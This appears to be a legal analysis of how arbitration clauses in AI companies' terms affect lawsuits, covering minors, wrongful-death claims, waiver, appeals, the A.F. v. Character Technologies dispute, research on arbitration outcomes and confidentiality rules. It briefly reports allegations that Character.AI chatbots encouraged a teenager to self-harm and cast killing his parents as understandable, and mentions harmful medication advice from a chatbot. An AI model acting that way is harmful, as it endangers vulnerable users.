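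IXL may still win. The mothers cited its terms throughout their complaint and wrote that their families "use IXL platforms". The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the mothers, once they knew of the terms, accepted them by letting their children keep using IXL. The mothers must prove that this use was involuntary, and compulsory school attendance is not enough to prove it. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it suggests that parents should, if they can, stop a child from using an AI tutor as soon as they start preparing a lawsuit about it.

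A new case may test these rules on ChatGPT. On October 13, 2026, a parent of two children in Hawaii filed a proposed nationwide class action over OpenAI's use of children's data. According to Bot Mutiny, the parent argues in the complaint that ChatGPT's terms are *void* for minors under California law. A contract that a minor can cancel is valid until the minor cancels it, so a company can point to the child's continued use of the product. A void contract never bound the child, so continued use should matter much less. If the judge rejects this argument, the outcome could depend on whether the parent also accepted the terms. OpenAI lets children use ChatGPT from age 13 with a parent's permission, but a parent who gives permission has not obviously agreed to arbitrate.

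### Companies and victims outside the contract

A user may sue a company that is not a party to the terms that contain the arbitration clause. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, sued Microsoft in California, alleging that it had raised their subscription prices by forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. In December 2025, Microsoft accused them of trying to dodge the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). Judge P. Casey Pitts questioned this argument at an April 2026 hearing (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). He later refused to compel arbitration but dismissed the subscribers' antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

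People and companies outside a contract can sometimes enforce its arbitration clause, mainly when the claim against them depends on the contract or when they acted as agents of the company that wrote it. These limits matter for AI because a model's developer, its investors, its cloud provider and the company that puts the model into an app may all be different firms. If a court lets only one of them enforce the clause, the case against the others can continue in public.

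Victims who never used the product are in a stronger position than customers. One of the four people in the San José case, whom the court papers call South Carolina Roe, alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. She discovered the images after his arrest. She is apparently not an X user, so it is hard to see how X's terms could decide where she sues. Ashley St. Clair, whose dispute over images made by Grok began in New York, had an X account. She conceded that she had seen the terms, and in June 2026 a federal judge in New York enforced the clause that names Texas courts.

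A case against OpenAI shows what a victim can get quickly from a public court. In April 2026 a woman sued the company in San Francisco because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a May hearing and give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

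### Claims after a death

When a user dies, the estate can bring the claim the user would have had, and it is normally bound by the user's arbitration agreement. Relatives can also sue for wrongful death, which compensates them for their own loss. State courts disagree about whether the user's agreement covers wrongful-death claims. The highest courts of Ohio and Illinois have let relatives who signed nothing go to court. In Texas, relatives must arbitrate because the state's highest court considers their rights to depend on the user's.

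Even a claim over a minor's death may not get a public hearing. A 16-year-old girl was killed after a 35-year-old man allegedly used the dating app Grindr to lure her to his home. A court ordered her estate to arbitrate its claims against Grindr. The estate is trying to undo the order, and Grindr argues that the rulings the estate relies on are not precedent, according to Law360's *Grindr Says Arbitration Order In Teen Death Suit Was Proper*.

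The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its arbitration clause in that case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, or in later suits over deaths. Doing so would be difficult because parents can sue for their own loss and a court might let the estate disaffirm a minor's contract. Asking to move a case about a child's death into a private hearing would also bring bad publicity.

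OpenAI has used the clause when less was at stake. In *Woodard v. OpenAI*, consumers and businesses sued OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel after a cyberattack on Mixpanel in November 2025 allegedly affected OpenAI accounts. OpenAI asked the court to order individual arbitration. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the plaintiffs dropped the case before responding, so no judge ruled on the clause. They may have had reasons other than the motion for dropping it.

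### Who decides what the clause covers?

If a court finds a contract between the right parties, it then decides whether the arbitration clause covers the claim. It usually does, because companies, including OpenAI, write their clauses broadly. Roblox's 2023 terms applied to any dispute "arising under or relating to" its terms or services, and the Central District of California readily found that this language covered R.G.'s data claims.

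Some contracts contain a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether a dispute must be arbitrated. Courts treat this clause as a separate agreement and enforce it when it is "clear and unmistakable", unless the user has a valid objection to the delegation clause itself. R.G.'s family had opened accounts under two versions of Roblox's terms. The 2023 version left disputes about the scope and validity of the arbitration clause to a court, while the 2025 version gave them to the arbitrator. The judge therefore decided the scope question for the older claims and sent the newer ones to arbitration without deciding it. The 2025 terms also assigned disputes about the *formation* of the contract to the arbitrator, but the judge still decided whether the family had agreed to the contract, because a delegation clause cannot settle that question when it is part of the contract in dispute.

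The family also argued that the clause was unconscionable. The judge found a little unfairness in the way Roblox imposed the terms, as with any take-it-or-leave-it contract, but none in their content. The family had complained about secrecy, fees and limits on mass arbitration without pointing to the specific terms. They also objected to losing public injunctions, but the 2025 terms let an arbitrator grant these. The judge then put the lawsuit on hold, denied as moot Roblox's motion to dismiss, and told the parties to file occasional reports on the arbitration. There will probably be no public ruling on whether the alleged data collection was legal.

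When a child disaffirms a contract that has a delegation clause, the wording of her lawyers' letter can determine whether a judge or an arbitrator decides if the contract binds her. D.K., a minor, played the mobile game *Coin Master*, in which people buy coins to spin a slot machine. Her lawyers wrote to its maker, Moon Active, that she disaffirmed "all contracts" with it. On December 9, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that this challenged the contract as a whole, which the delegation clause left to the arbitrator. As Maatman, Anderson and Bjork explain in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, D.K. would have needed to disaffirm the delegation clause specifically to get a decision from the judge.

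A California appeals court had ruled differently in 2024, refusing to send a minor's claims against the games company Electronic Arts to arbitration. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because the minor had disaffirmed "any" contract rather than "all contracts". This distinction is very fine, and Justia's summary of *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* even describes him as disaffirming "all of his contracts". The children suing OpenAI should not have this problem, because OpenAI's current terms let the courts decide whether its clause is enforceable.

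### Losing the right to arbitrate

A company can waive, or lose, its right to arbitrate by acting as if it wants a court to decide the case. Roblox did so in *Uhl v. Roblox*. A father discovered that an adult had sent his daughter inappropriate messages through the game, and he filed a proposed class action in California state court. Roblox moved the case to federal court, opposed his attempt to move it back, and asked the judge to dismiss all his claims. It moved to compel arbitration on August 28, 2024, after the father had amended his complaint again, according to the trial judge's 2026 order.

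The Ninth Circuit ruled on September 3, 2026, that Roblox had waited too long to seek arbitration. *Play Now, Arbitrate Later*, by the lawyer Sandy (2026), summarises the two sides. The majority thought that a company seeking a ruling on the merits has made a strategic choice to use the court. Roblox said it had not known which version of its terms the father had accepted, partly because he would not hand over the information. The majority replied that Roblox should have filed its motion to compel arbitration first and asked for the information afterwards. The dissenting judge objected that the court had never before treated every motion to dismiss on the merits, or a move to federal court, as a waiver of the right to arbitrate.

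The rule gives companies a reason to raise arbitration before a case has produced much of a public record. Sandy also advises them to write into their terms that the arbitrator, not a judge, decides questions of waiver.

In July 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in San Diego to dismiss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit, arguing that she had consented to its privacy policy, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). If that motion fails and OpenAI then asks for arbitration, the user could cite *Uhl* to argue that OpenAI has already chosen the court.

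### How an appeal can stop the lawsuit

The father in *Uhl* won, but the dispute over where to hear his case lasted two years after Roblox filed its motion. A large part of the reason is that the Federal Arbitration Act lets companies appeal at once if a judge refuses to compel arbitration. Normally, the losing side in federal court must wait until a case ends to appeal. Users who lose the motion usually have to go through the arbitration before they can appeal.

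The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened this right in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023). Abraham Bielski had sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for failing to replace money that fraudsters took from users' accounts. The trial judge refused to compel arbitration, and Coinbase appealed. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial judge must pause the whole case until the appeal ends.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on an older principle that a trial court gives up control of whatever is under appeal. The appeal concerned whether the case belonged in court at all, so the trial court had to pause the whole case. He also reasoned that a company gains little from winning its appeal if it has already paid for discovery and perhaps a trial, and that the cost might push it into settling. He responded to plaintiffs' worries about baseless appeals by noting that appeals courts can dismiss them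 quickly.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that Congress had created the right to appeal without adding an automatic halt, although it had written one into other laws. She would have let each trial judge weigh the harm to both sides. An automatic halt treats a claim that a product is injuring children like a dispute over a subscription fee, even though witnesses forget and the product stays on sale during the appeal.

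Since 2024, an appeal of this kind has no longer automatically halted a case in California's state courts. That matters for several of the main suits against OpenAI, which families have brought in state court in San Francisco. In federal court, xAI can still appeal in *Rose* and halt the case during the appeal. It has no similar right in *Skaggs*, where it lost a motion about which court should hear the case.

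### *A.F. v. Character Technologies*

The threat of such an appeal shaped the best-documented dispute over an AI company's arbitration clause. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters. A.F., a mother in East Texas, alleges that its chatbots encouraged her teenage son, who has autism, to cut himself and presented killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She sued on December 9, 2024, in federal court in Marshall, Texas, and a second family joined the suit on behalf of an 11-year-old. The families sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which they accused of helping to develop the product. Among other things, they asked the court to take the app offline until the company had fixed it.

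In March 2025 Google and the founders asked the judge to send the case to individual arbitration. They relied on Character.AI's terms, which required arbitration of every past or future dispute between the company and a user, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). As in the Microsoft case, a company outside the contract was trying to use its arbitration clause. Cases such as R.G.'s gave the defendants some support, because judges there held that a young user could not take the benefits of a service while rejecting its terms.

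The parents answered two weeks later that the company had "buried" the clause in its terms and could not enforce it against children. But they agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable. According to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025), they complained that a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy had left them no practical choice. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, signed by her lawyers, A.F. later explained that if the family had persuaded the judge to refuse arbitration, Character.AI could have appealed, and the case would have stopped under *Coinbase* for longer than an arbitrator was likely to take. The two years in *Uhl* suggest this was a reasonable guess. The judge put the lawsuit on hold, and the family began an arbitration to challenge the clause.

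In *Testimony of A.F*, A.F. (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025, that Character.AI relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. She accused the company of refusing to take part after the family filed for arbitration, and of making her son testify under oath while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him. In later written answers, she added that the company paid the arbitrator's fees late and questioned her son for no more than ten minutes.

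Character.AI could reply that it had an ordinary reason to question the teenager, since it was trying to prove that he accepted its terms, and that the family chose to have an arbitrator decide whether he did. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because both of A.F.'s accounts come from one side of the dispute and an arbitration has no public docket showing when the company paid or why the arbitrator allowed the questioning.

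The family won a partial award in arbitration and, by October 1, 2025, had asked the judge to restart the lawsuit, as reported in Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay On Chatbot* (2025). A magistrate judge did so later that month. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found the claims fell outside the arbitration clause. A.F. says in her written answers that the family won because the clause was not enforceable against her son. The second reason could apply to any child who used the app, while the first might depend on the wording of one contract. But an award sets no precedent, so another family could not have relied on either reason.

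A.F.'s complaint was public from the first day, and she described her son's experience to the Senate while the lawsuit was on hold. But the dispute over the forum delayed the family's case and kept the public from seeing evidence that discovery might have produced in the meantime. A.F. pointed out that the federal court in Marshall is known for moving quickly through discovery, and that ten months after filing, the family was back where it would have started. She also said that nobody knew how many other children had been harmed while the family waited.

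In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including some in Texas. By then A.F.'s case was 13 months old, and the parties had spent more than seven of those months arguing over where it should be heard.

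## How many people use arbitration and how they fare

A.F.'s family had lawyers, a serious claim and the patience to spend months arguing about where to bring it. Researchers agree that most people who have accepted an arbitration clause never file anything, but they disagree about how good the outcomes are for the few who do.

Research supports three findings. Very few people file for arbitration, companies that arbitrate frequently tend to win more than companies that rarely do, and people who file sometimes do reasonably well, especially with a good lawyer. These findings are compatible, so evidence for one does not refute another. Nearly all the evidence comes from disputes with banks, brokers, employers and other ordinary businesses, and none of the studies below covers harm from an AI product.

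### How few people file

In 2010 Congress told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a new federal agency, to study arbitration clauses in financial contracts. For its 2015 report, the CFPB examined 850 consumer contracts, 1,847 arbitrations, 3,462 individual lawsuits in federal court, 562 class actions and 419 class settlements, among other records, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015). The arbitrations were American Arbitration Association (AAA) cases from 2010 to 2012, or about 616 a year. Tens of millions of people had contracts with arbitration clauses at the time.

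Class actions reached far more people. The CFPB found that over five years, at least 160 million people were eligible for money or other relief from class settlements, which totaled about $2.7 billion, including lawyers' fees. That is only about $17 per eligible person, and many of them never received a payment.

The CFPB suggested that there were few filings because people who know they have been harmed often lose too little to make a case worth their time. It rejected the explanation that customers had few complaints. It also found that more than 75 percent of the consumers it surveyed did not know whether their contract had an arbitration clause. Of those whose contract did have one, fewer than 7 percent realised that it limited their right to sue.

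*Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) covers 40,775 consumer, employment and injury cases filed between 2010 and 2016. It uses records published under a California law by four arbitration providers: the AAA, JAMS, a smaller private firm called ADR Services, and the system that the health insurer Kaiser uses for malpractice claims by its own patients.

After *Concepcion* closed off many class actions, total arbitration filings rose from about 400 a month to about 505. (The article gives 614, but its total of 34,364 filings over 68 months works out to 505.) Business groups had predicted that customers would bring small claims themselves, without lawyers. But consumers without lawyers filed slightly fewer cases than before, 55 a month instead of 62, and employees without lawyers filed 23 instead of 36. Lawyers accounted for the growth, partly by filing hundreds of similar claims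 at once.

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) cites a total of 68,000 AAA consumer cases in 2020, while Chandrasekher and Horton had found 14,691 over an earlier seven-year period. Coordinated filings probably explain much of the increase, so it does not show that individual customers had started to use arbitration on their own. Egan and colleagues also note that the 2020 total is about five times the number of consumer-protection lawsuits filed that year. This comparison overstates how many people use arbitration relative to lawsuits, because one lawsuit can be a class action for a million people.

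The number of cases is small even though the clauses are very common. Horton found them at more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 companies that sell to consumers, including all those in telecommunications, media, transportation, and food and drug stores.

### Estlund's estimate of missing claims

*The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (Estlund, 2018) estimates how many employment claims people never file, since these can't be counted directly. Some American workers have to arbitrate and others can sue. If both groups were equally likely to bring a claim, the number of lawsuits would indicate how many arbitrations to expect.

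Estlund used a survey by Alexander Colvin, a scholar of labour relations, which found that 56 percent of private-sector workers without a union, about 60 million people, had to arbitrate disputes with their employers. She then estimated how many arbitrations they filed in 2016. Because the AAA handles about half of employment arbitration agreements, she doubled its caseload and got 5,126. She seems to have used the AAA's average for 2012 to 2016, since doubling its 2016 count of 2,879 would give 5,758, but the difference hardly affects the result.

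Workers filed about 31,000 employment lawsuits in federal court that year, or 26,300 after Estlund removed a share for government employees, who rarely have to arbitrate. If only the 44 percent of workers who were free to sue had brought those cases, the other 56 percent would be expected to bring about 33,500 arbitrations at the same rate. But some of the lawsuits probably came from workers who had agreed to arbitrate and sued anyway. If, at the extreme, all such workers went to court first, the expected number falls to 14,700. Estlund subtracted the 5,126 arbitrations actually filed and estimated that between 9,600 and 28,400 claims were missing.

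She considered this far too low because it ignored state courts and group lawsuits. She added an estimated 195,000 state cases and 350,000 workers in group suits over wages, assuming 7,000 such suits with 50 workers each. The same calculation then gives 315,000 to 722,000 missing claims a year. On these figures, workers who must arbitrate file fewer than 2 percent of the expected claims.

The larger estimate depends heavily on the group suits. Most of those 350,000 workers did not file anything themselves, and the figure of 50 per suit is an assumption. Without the group suits, the range would be about 119,000 to 277,000, and the workers would be filing roughly 2 to 4 percent of the expected claims. The state figure is also rough, since it assumes that employment disputes are the same share of lawsuits as of verdicts. But it leaves out California and several other jurisdictions, so it is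 more likely to be too low than too high.

Estlund also acknowledges that employers with arbitration clauses may differ from other employers. They tend to be larger and might break the law less often. Some offer mediation or an internal complaints procedure that settles disputes before anyone files. Some may also have adopted arbitration because they expected claims. These uncertainties make the exact number unreliable, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

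She explains the gap mainly by how lawyers choose cases. Surveys suggest that employment lawyers accept only about a tenth of the people who approach them, even when the case could go to court. These lawyers usually get paid only if the client wins, so if they expect a lower chance of winning and a smaller award in arbitration, they will turn down some cases that would have been barely worth taking to court.

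### What happens to people who do file

Arbitration can be cheap for the person who brings the claim. Chandrasekher and Horton found that claimants in cases that reached an award paid an average of $1,114 towards the arbitrator's fees, and most paid nothing. JAMS employment cases cost an average of $37,297 in arbitrators' fees, of which the employee paid $62. These figures exclude the fees of the claimant's own lawyer. Cases that went to an award took less than 11 months on average, while a government survey of state courts in 2005 found an average of 26.6 months for jury trials and 20.8 months for trials before a judge.

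The results varied widely. Chandrasekher and Horton counted a win when the arbitrator named the individual as the prevailing party. If the records named no prevailing party, they counted any award of more than $1 in damages or lawyers' fees as a win.

| Provider and type of case | Awards | Individuals who won | Wins without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, consumer | 4,570 | 33% | 29% |
| AAA, employment | 1,659 | 22% | 10% |
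| JAMS, consumer | 289 | 21% | 6% |
| JAMS, employment | 310 | 31% | 10% |
| JAMS, injury and similar claims | 107 | 24% | 18% |
| ADR Services, injury and similar claims | 535 | 67% | 42% |
| ADR Services, employment | 174 | 59% | 50% (two people) |
| Kaiser, mostly malpractice | 980 | 16% | Under 1% |

People without lawyers did badly almost everywhere. This counts against the US Chamber of Commerce's argument to the Supreme Court in *Epic Systems* that arbitration is simple enough for ordinary people to use alone. Some may have had no lawyer because their claims were weak. But a person with a good claim may also fail to find one and then lose because the procedure is harder than it looks.

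Colvin and Mark Gough studied more than 10,000 AAA employment cases that closed between 2003 and 2013. According to Estlund, employees won something in 19.1 percent of them, compared with 29.7 percent of discrimination cases in federal court and 57 percent of employment cases in state court that did not involve civil rights. The median award for winning employees was $36,500 in arbitration, $176,426 in the federal cases and $85,560 in the state ones.

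The CFPB's results for consumers look even worse. Of 1,060 arbitrations from 2010 and 2011, 341 ended with an arbitrator's decision. Consumers who disputed a debt won relief in 7 of 66 cases, and those with other claims won relief in 25 of 92. According to JD Supra's summary of the findings, *The Beginning of the End of Arbitration*, arbitrators were much more likely to grant relief to companies and gave them a larger share of what they asked for. Many of the companies' claims were for unpaid debts, which are often easy to prove.

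Defenders of arbitration cite other studies. The Searle Civil Justice Institute examined 301 AAA consumer awards from 2007 and found that consumers won 60 percent of the time with a lawyer and 45 percent without one. Samuel Estreicher and other scholars concluded from early employment data that workers, especially low-income workers, were more likely to get a hearing and some remedy in arbitration than in court, although the sums were smaller. Estlund objects that these early cases came disproportionately from executives who had negotiated their own contracts. In newer AAA data, Estreicher and two colleagues found that employees won 22.4 percent of awards, close to Colvin and Gough's figure. The HR Policy Association, a business group, argued in *Epic Systems* that arbitration helps employees because companies have fewer chances to defeat a claim before a hearing.

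### Why the win rates conflict

Any comparison with court depends on which court cases a researcher counts. The court results that Estlund cites come largely from trials, and judges have usually thrown out many of the weakest claims before then, on a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment. Counting those early defeats lowers the win rate in court. Arbitrators generally grant fewer such motions, so more weak claims survive until the award. An arbitration win rate of 20 or 30 percent can therefore look poor compared with trials but better compared with all court judgments.

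Kaiser is an exception. Of the 459 patients without lawyers whose cases ended in a decision, 377 lost at summary judgment, before any full hearing.

Settlements distort win rates in both arbitration and court. Johnston and Zywicki (2015) make this their main objection to the CFPB's report in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Arbitration Study*. They argue that a typical arbitration ends in a settlement, and that the CFPB had no data on what consumers received in those settlements. In their view, the CFPB should have compared class settlements with arbitration settlements, not with arbitration awards. They also suggest that some companies settle weak class actions only to avoid the cost of discovery, so a large settlement does not prove serious wrongdoing.

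They are right about the missing settlement data. If a company settles with everyone who has a strong claim and fights the rest, its customers will win few awards even though many of them got what they wanted. But the settlements could also be poor, since a claimant with little chance of a large award has little to bargain with. Without the settlement amounts, neither side can prove its case.

Settlements also make win rates hard to interpret, a point Chandrasekher and Horton take from an older theory of litigation. Two sides that expect the same result have every reason to settle and save the cost of a hearing, so the remaining cases are those in which they disagree, and these should be close. If both sides are equally well informed, claimants will win about half of these cases whether the law is generous or harsh. A win rate far from half suggests that one side judges its chances better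 or has a reason to keep fighting, but it is little evidence of whether the arbitrator was fair.

The figures also depend on who filed the case. Chandrasekher and Horton included claims that companies brought against individuals, because some providers did not record who had filed. In AAA consumer cases, where they could tell who had filed, individuals who had filed were 36.9 percentage points more likely to win than those who had not, with other factors held constant. An overall win rate of 33 percent thus combines people who brought a complaint with people whom a company pursued over a debt.

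A win rate, even if perfectly measured, leaves out everyone who did not file. Suppose an AI company overcharges 100,000 subscribers by $60 each, or $6 million in total, and ten of them go to arbitration. The company refunds four at once. The other six continue to an award, and four win. The win rate is 67 percent, and eight of the ten claimants have their money back. The company has paid $480 in refunds and perhaps a few thousand dollars per case in arbitrators' fees, but it has kept more than $5.9 million because the 99,990 subscribers who did not file got nothing.

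A published win rate can also understate how well claimants fare. Suppose 100 people file claims over injuries and 80 accept good settlements. The other 20 have weak claims, and only two of them win. The published win rate is 10 percent, although 82 of the 100 received money.

### Companies that arbitrate often

A customer usually arbitrates once in a lifetime, while a large company may do so hundreds of times. Researchers call such a company a repeat player. Critics suspect that arbitrators, who are paid by the case, favour repeat players so that these companies will choose them again. In 2015, more than three dozen arbitrators told the *New York Times* that they felt beholden to companies.

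The records show that companies have an advantage when they arbitrate often. In AAA consumer cases, Chandrasekher and Horton found that individuals won 48 percent of the time against companies that appeared once and 25 percent of the time against those that appeared more often. After they controlled for the type of dispute, the claimant's lawyer and other factors, facing one of the more frequent users still lowered a consumer's chance of winning by 23.4 percentage points. For employees, facing the most frequent users lowered it by 14.9 points.

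The Searle report offered the innocent explanation that experienced companies may recognise strong claims and settle them, so that mostly weak ones reach an arbitrator. In its sample, companies already known to the AAA settled 71 percent of their cases, compared with 55 percent for the others. Chandrasekher and Horton tested this explanation on their larger sample and found little support. In most categories, frequent users were no more likely to settle than companies that appeared once, and the AAA's most frequent employers were about 10 percentage points less likely to. The exception was ADR Services, where frequent users settled more often.

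The evidence that arbitrators reward particular companies is weaker. If they did, a company should do best before an arbitrator who has already heard one of its cases. Colvin found this pattern in AAA employment awards from 2003 to 2007, where employees won 12 percent of cases when the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator and 23 percent otherwise. But in Chandrasekher and Horton's newer data, employees were 8.2 percentage points more likely to win in such cases. They defined a repeat meeting more strictly, excluding the first case between a company and an arbitrator because the arbitrator could not yet know that the company would return. Experience may therefore explain part of the companies' advantage, since they know the procedure, keep useful records and have seen the same arguments before.

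Claimants also tend to do better with experienced law firms. Kaiser patients won 36 percent of their cases with firms that had handled Kaiser arbitrations before, and 14 percent with firms that had not. In JAMS employment cases, claimants' chance of winning was 55 percentage points higher with one group of experienced firms than without a lawyer. These firms also settled more often, so they may choose better cases as well as argue them better. In AAA consumer cases, though, claimants with the busiest firms did slightly worse than those without lawyers.

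### How brokers choose their arbitrators

Egan and colleagues studied how arbitrators were chosen in 4,699 disputes between investors and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Nearly every brokerage contract in the United States requires arbitration through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. The median claim in the study was $240,000, and the median award was 35 percent of the amount requested.

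FINRA's procedure resembles a natural experiment. A computer draws a random list of arbitrators, typically ten names under the rules in force for most of the period. Each side can strike a limited number and ranks the rest, and the person with the best combined ranking gets the case. If both sides knew the candidates equally well, the investor would strike those who favour brokers and the broker would strike those who favour investors, which would usually leave someone in the middle.

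To test this, the study compared how much different arbitrators awarded in similar cases. An arbitrator one standard deviation more favourable to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on a median claim. Arbitrators who favoured the industry were also 50 percent more likely to be selected than those who favoured consumers. The full random lists of candidates, available for 536 cases, showed that brokers were better than investors at striking out unfavourable names. Their advantage shrank when the investor had a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

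The authors then built a mathematical model to estimate how much this costs investors. In the model, arbitrators care about a fair result but earn money only when they are selected. Brokers know each arbitrator's record, but investors do not. Brokers can therefore strike out arbitrators who seem generous to investors, while investors don't know which ones to strike out for being harsh. This gives every arbitrator a reason to lean a little towards the industry, so even an investor who chooses well must choose from a pool that leans that way.

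According to the model, investors would receive about $60,000 more per case on average if neither side had a say in selecting arbitrators. About 60 percent of this effect comes from the brokers' better choices and 40 percent from the shift in the whole pool of arbitrators. Very large claims raise the average. The differences between arbitrators and the uneven selection come directly from the case records, not from the model.

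One counterintuitive result is that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by about $45,000, because arbitrators would value the job more and have more reason to please the better-informed side. Letting each side reject more candidates would also hurt investors. Reforms that seem to help consumers can therefore backfire if consumers know nothing about the candidates.

The AAA and JAMS use similar selection methods, so the problem may extend beyond finance. It probably matters less for AI companies at present. A company needs a record of past awards to predict how an arbitrator will rule, and few arbitrators can have decided many claims about chatbots.

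### What may differ for injuries from AI

People with serious physical injuries, like the man who followed a chatbot's advice on his medicines, have more at stake than a customer disputing a bank fee. They may file more often than the financial studies suggest, unless a liability cap like OpenAI's discourages lawyers from taking their cases.

Psychological harm could produce fewer claims. A person who becomes dependent on a chatbot, or more depressed while using it, may not attribute the harm to it. Even if they do, they would have to separate the chatbot's influence from other influences in their life. Their condition may also leave them unable to pursue a claim, and a child would need an adult to notice the problem and act.

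Kaiser's malpractice cases are probably the closest comparison to AI injury claims in these studies, because patients also have to prove a complicated cause of an injury, usually with expert witnesses. Patients won 16 percent of decided cases, compared with about 27 percent for malpractice plaintiffs in state courts. Patients without a lawyer almost never won. The 67 percent win rate for injury claims at ADR Services is less useful. Chandrasekher and Horton think some defendants there were individuals whose insurers were also in the case, and such disputes have little in common with a claim about a model's design.

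The choice of arbitrator might also matter, since OpenAI's terms allow either a retired judge or a lawyer. In JAMS injury cases, claimants won 19 percent of cases before former judges and 45 percent of those before practising lawyers. But only 22 of the cases went to practising lawyers, and in AAA employment cases employees did better before former judges. This is too little evidence to predict how an AI case would go.

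Chandrasekher and Horton studied four arbitration providers, but not NAM, the one OpenAI's terms name for disputes with ChatGPT users. At the time of their research, NAM displayed its California consumer cases online but did not let people download them, so anyone calculating a win rate would have had to copy the records by hand.

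## What arbitration keeps secret and what must be disclosed

Chandrasekher and Horton could study thousands of arbitrations because California requires arbitration providers to publish a few facts about each case. The providers publish almost nothing else. The customer and the company may be free to say much more, depending on the provider's rules, the contract and any settlement.

People who call arbitration confidential may mean that outsiders cannot attend the hearing, that the two sides must not talk about the case, or that nobody publishes the award. A case can have one of these features without the others. After a private hearing, for instance, a customer may be free to tell a newspaper what happened.

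### What the providers' rules require

The American Arbitration Association's *2025 Consumer Arbitration Rules* require the association and the arbitrator to keep hearings private and to keep "all matters relating to the arbitration or the award" confidential. They do not impose this duty on the customer or the company, but either side can ask the arbitrator for a confidentiality order, and the arbitrator can protect trade secrets. In a dispute about an AI model, the company would probably ask for such an order before handing over internal test results.

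JAMS's *Comprehensive Arbitration Rules & Procedures* similarly require JAMS and the arbitrator to keep the arbitration confidential, except in court proceedings to challenge or enforce an award.

For ChatGPT users, the important rules are NAM's *Comprehensive Dispute Resolution Rules and Procedures* (2025), which NAM applies to cases that arise from a contract clause. Under these rules, everything filed with NAM stays private, and all communications and testimony at an arbitration "shall remain confidential". The rules do not specify who must keep them confidential. If the duty extends to the parties, a user could not tell a reporter what an OpenAI engineer said at the hearing, even though OpenAI's own terms do not forbid it.

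The wording of the same rule suggests that it does not bind the parties in arbitration. For mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate, NAM expressly includes "the parties" among those who must keep the matter confidential, but it does not do so for arbitration. No court seems to have settled the point, so a cautious lawyer would advise a client not to repeat testimony.

Even on the stricter reading, people should be able to describe what happened to them before the case began. The man who asked about two medicines had his chat log and hospital records before he filed anything. If submitting the log to NAM made it private, as a company might argue, either side could hide any document by filing it.

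NAM's rule could harm later claimants more, because it makes arbitration testimony inadmissible in other cases unless the law or a judge requires otherwise. If an engineer admitted under oath that OpenAI had known about a defect, the next injured user might be unable to use the admission. By contrast, lawyers in court regularly confront witnesses with what they said in earlier lawsuits.

People who are free to talk about an arbitration may still have little record of the hearing to share. Under the AAA and JAMS rules, a hearing is transcribed only if one side arranges and pays for a transcript, and nobody may record the hearing in another way without the other side's agreement or the arbitrator's permission.

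| | AAA | JAMS | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Private | Private, but people with a direct interest may attend | Private unless the parties or the arbitrator decide otherwise |
| Who must keep the case confidential | The AAA and the arbitrator | JAMS and the arbitrator | Not specified |
| Reasons for the award | Brief explanation, unless the parties agree otherwise | Concise reasons, unless the parties agree otherwise | Not required |

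The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is more open about awards than its confidentiality rule suggests. According to its document *The AAA's 2024–2025 Arbitration Rule Changes*, the AAA publishes consumer and employment awards with the parties' names removed but the arbitrator's name left in. It withholds awards that only record a settlement, unless the parties agree to publication. An outsider could therefore learn that an arbitrator found a chatbot's safety warnings inadequate, but might not be able to tell which company made the chatbot.

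### Silence by contract and by settlement

A company that wants more secrecy than the provider's rules offer can write it into the contract. The AAA's confidentiality rule does not apply where the parties have agreed otherwise, so it would not override SpaceXSI's fallback clause, which forbids both sides from revealing even that an arbitration exists. Secrecy and arbitration terms often appear in the same document. Horton notes that the contract that sent Sheri Shelton's case against Walmart to arbitration was titled "Non-Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Agreement".

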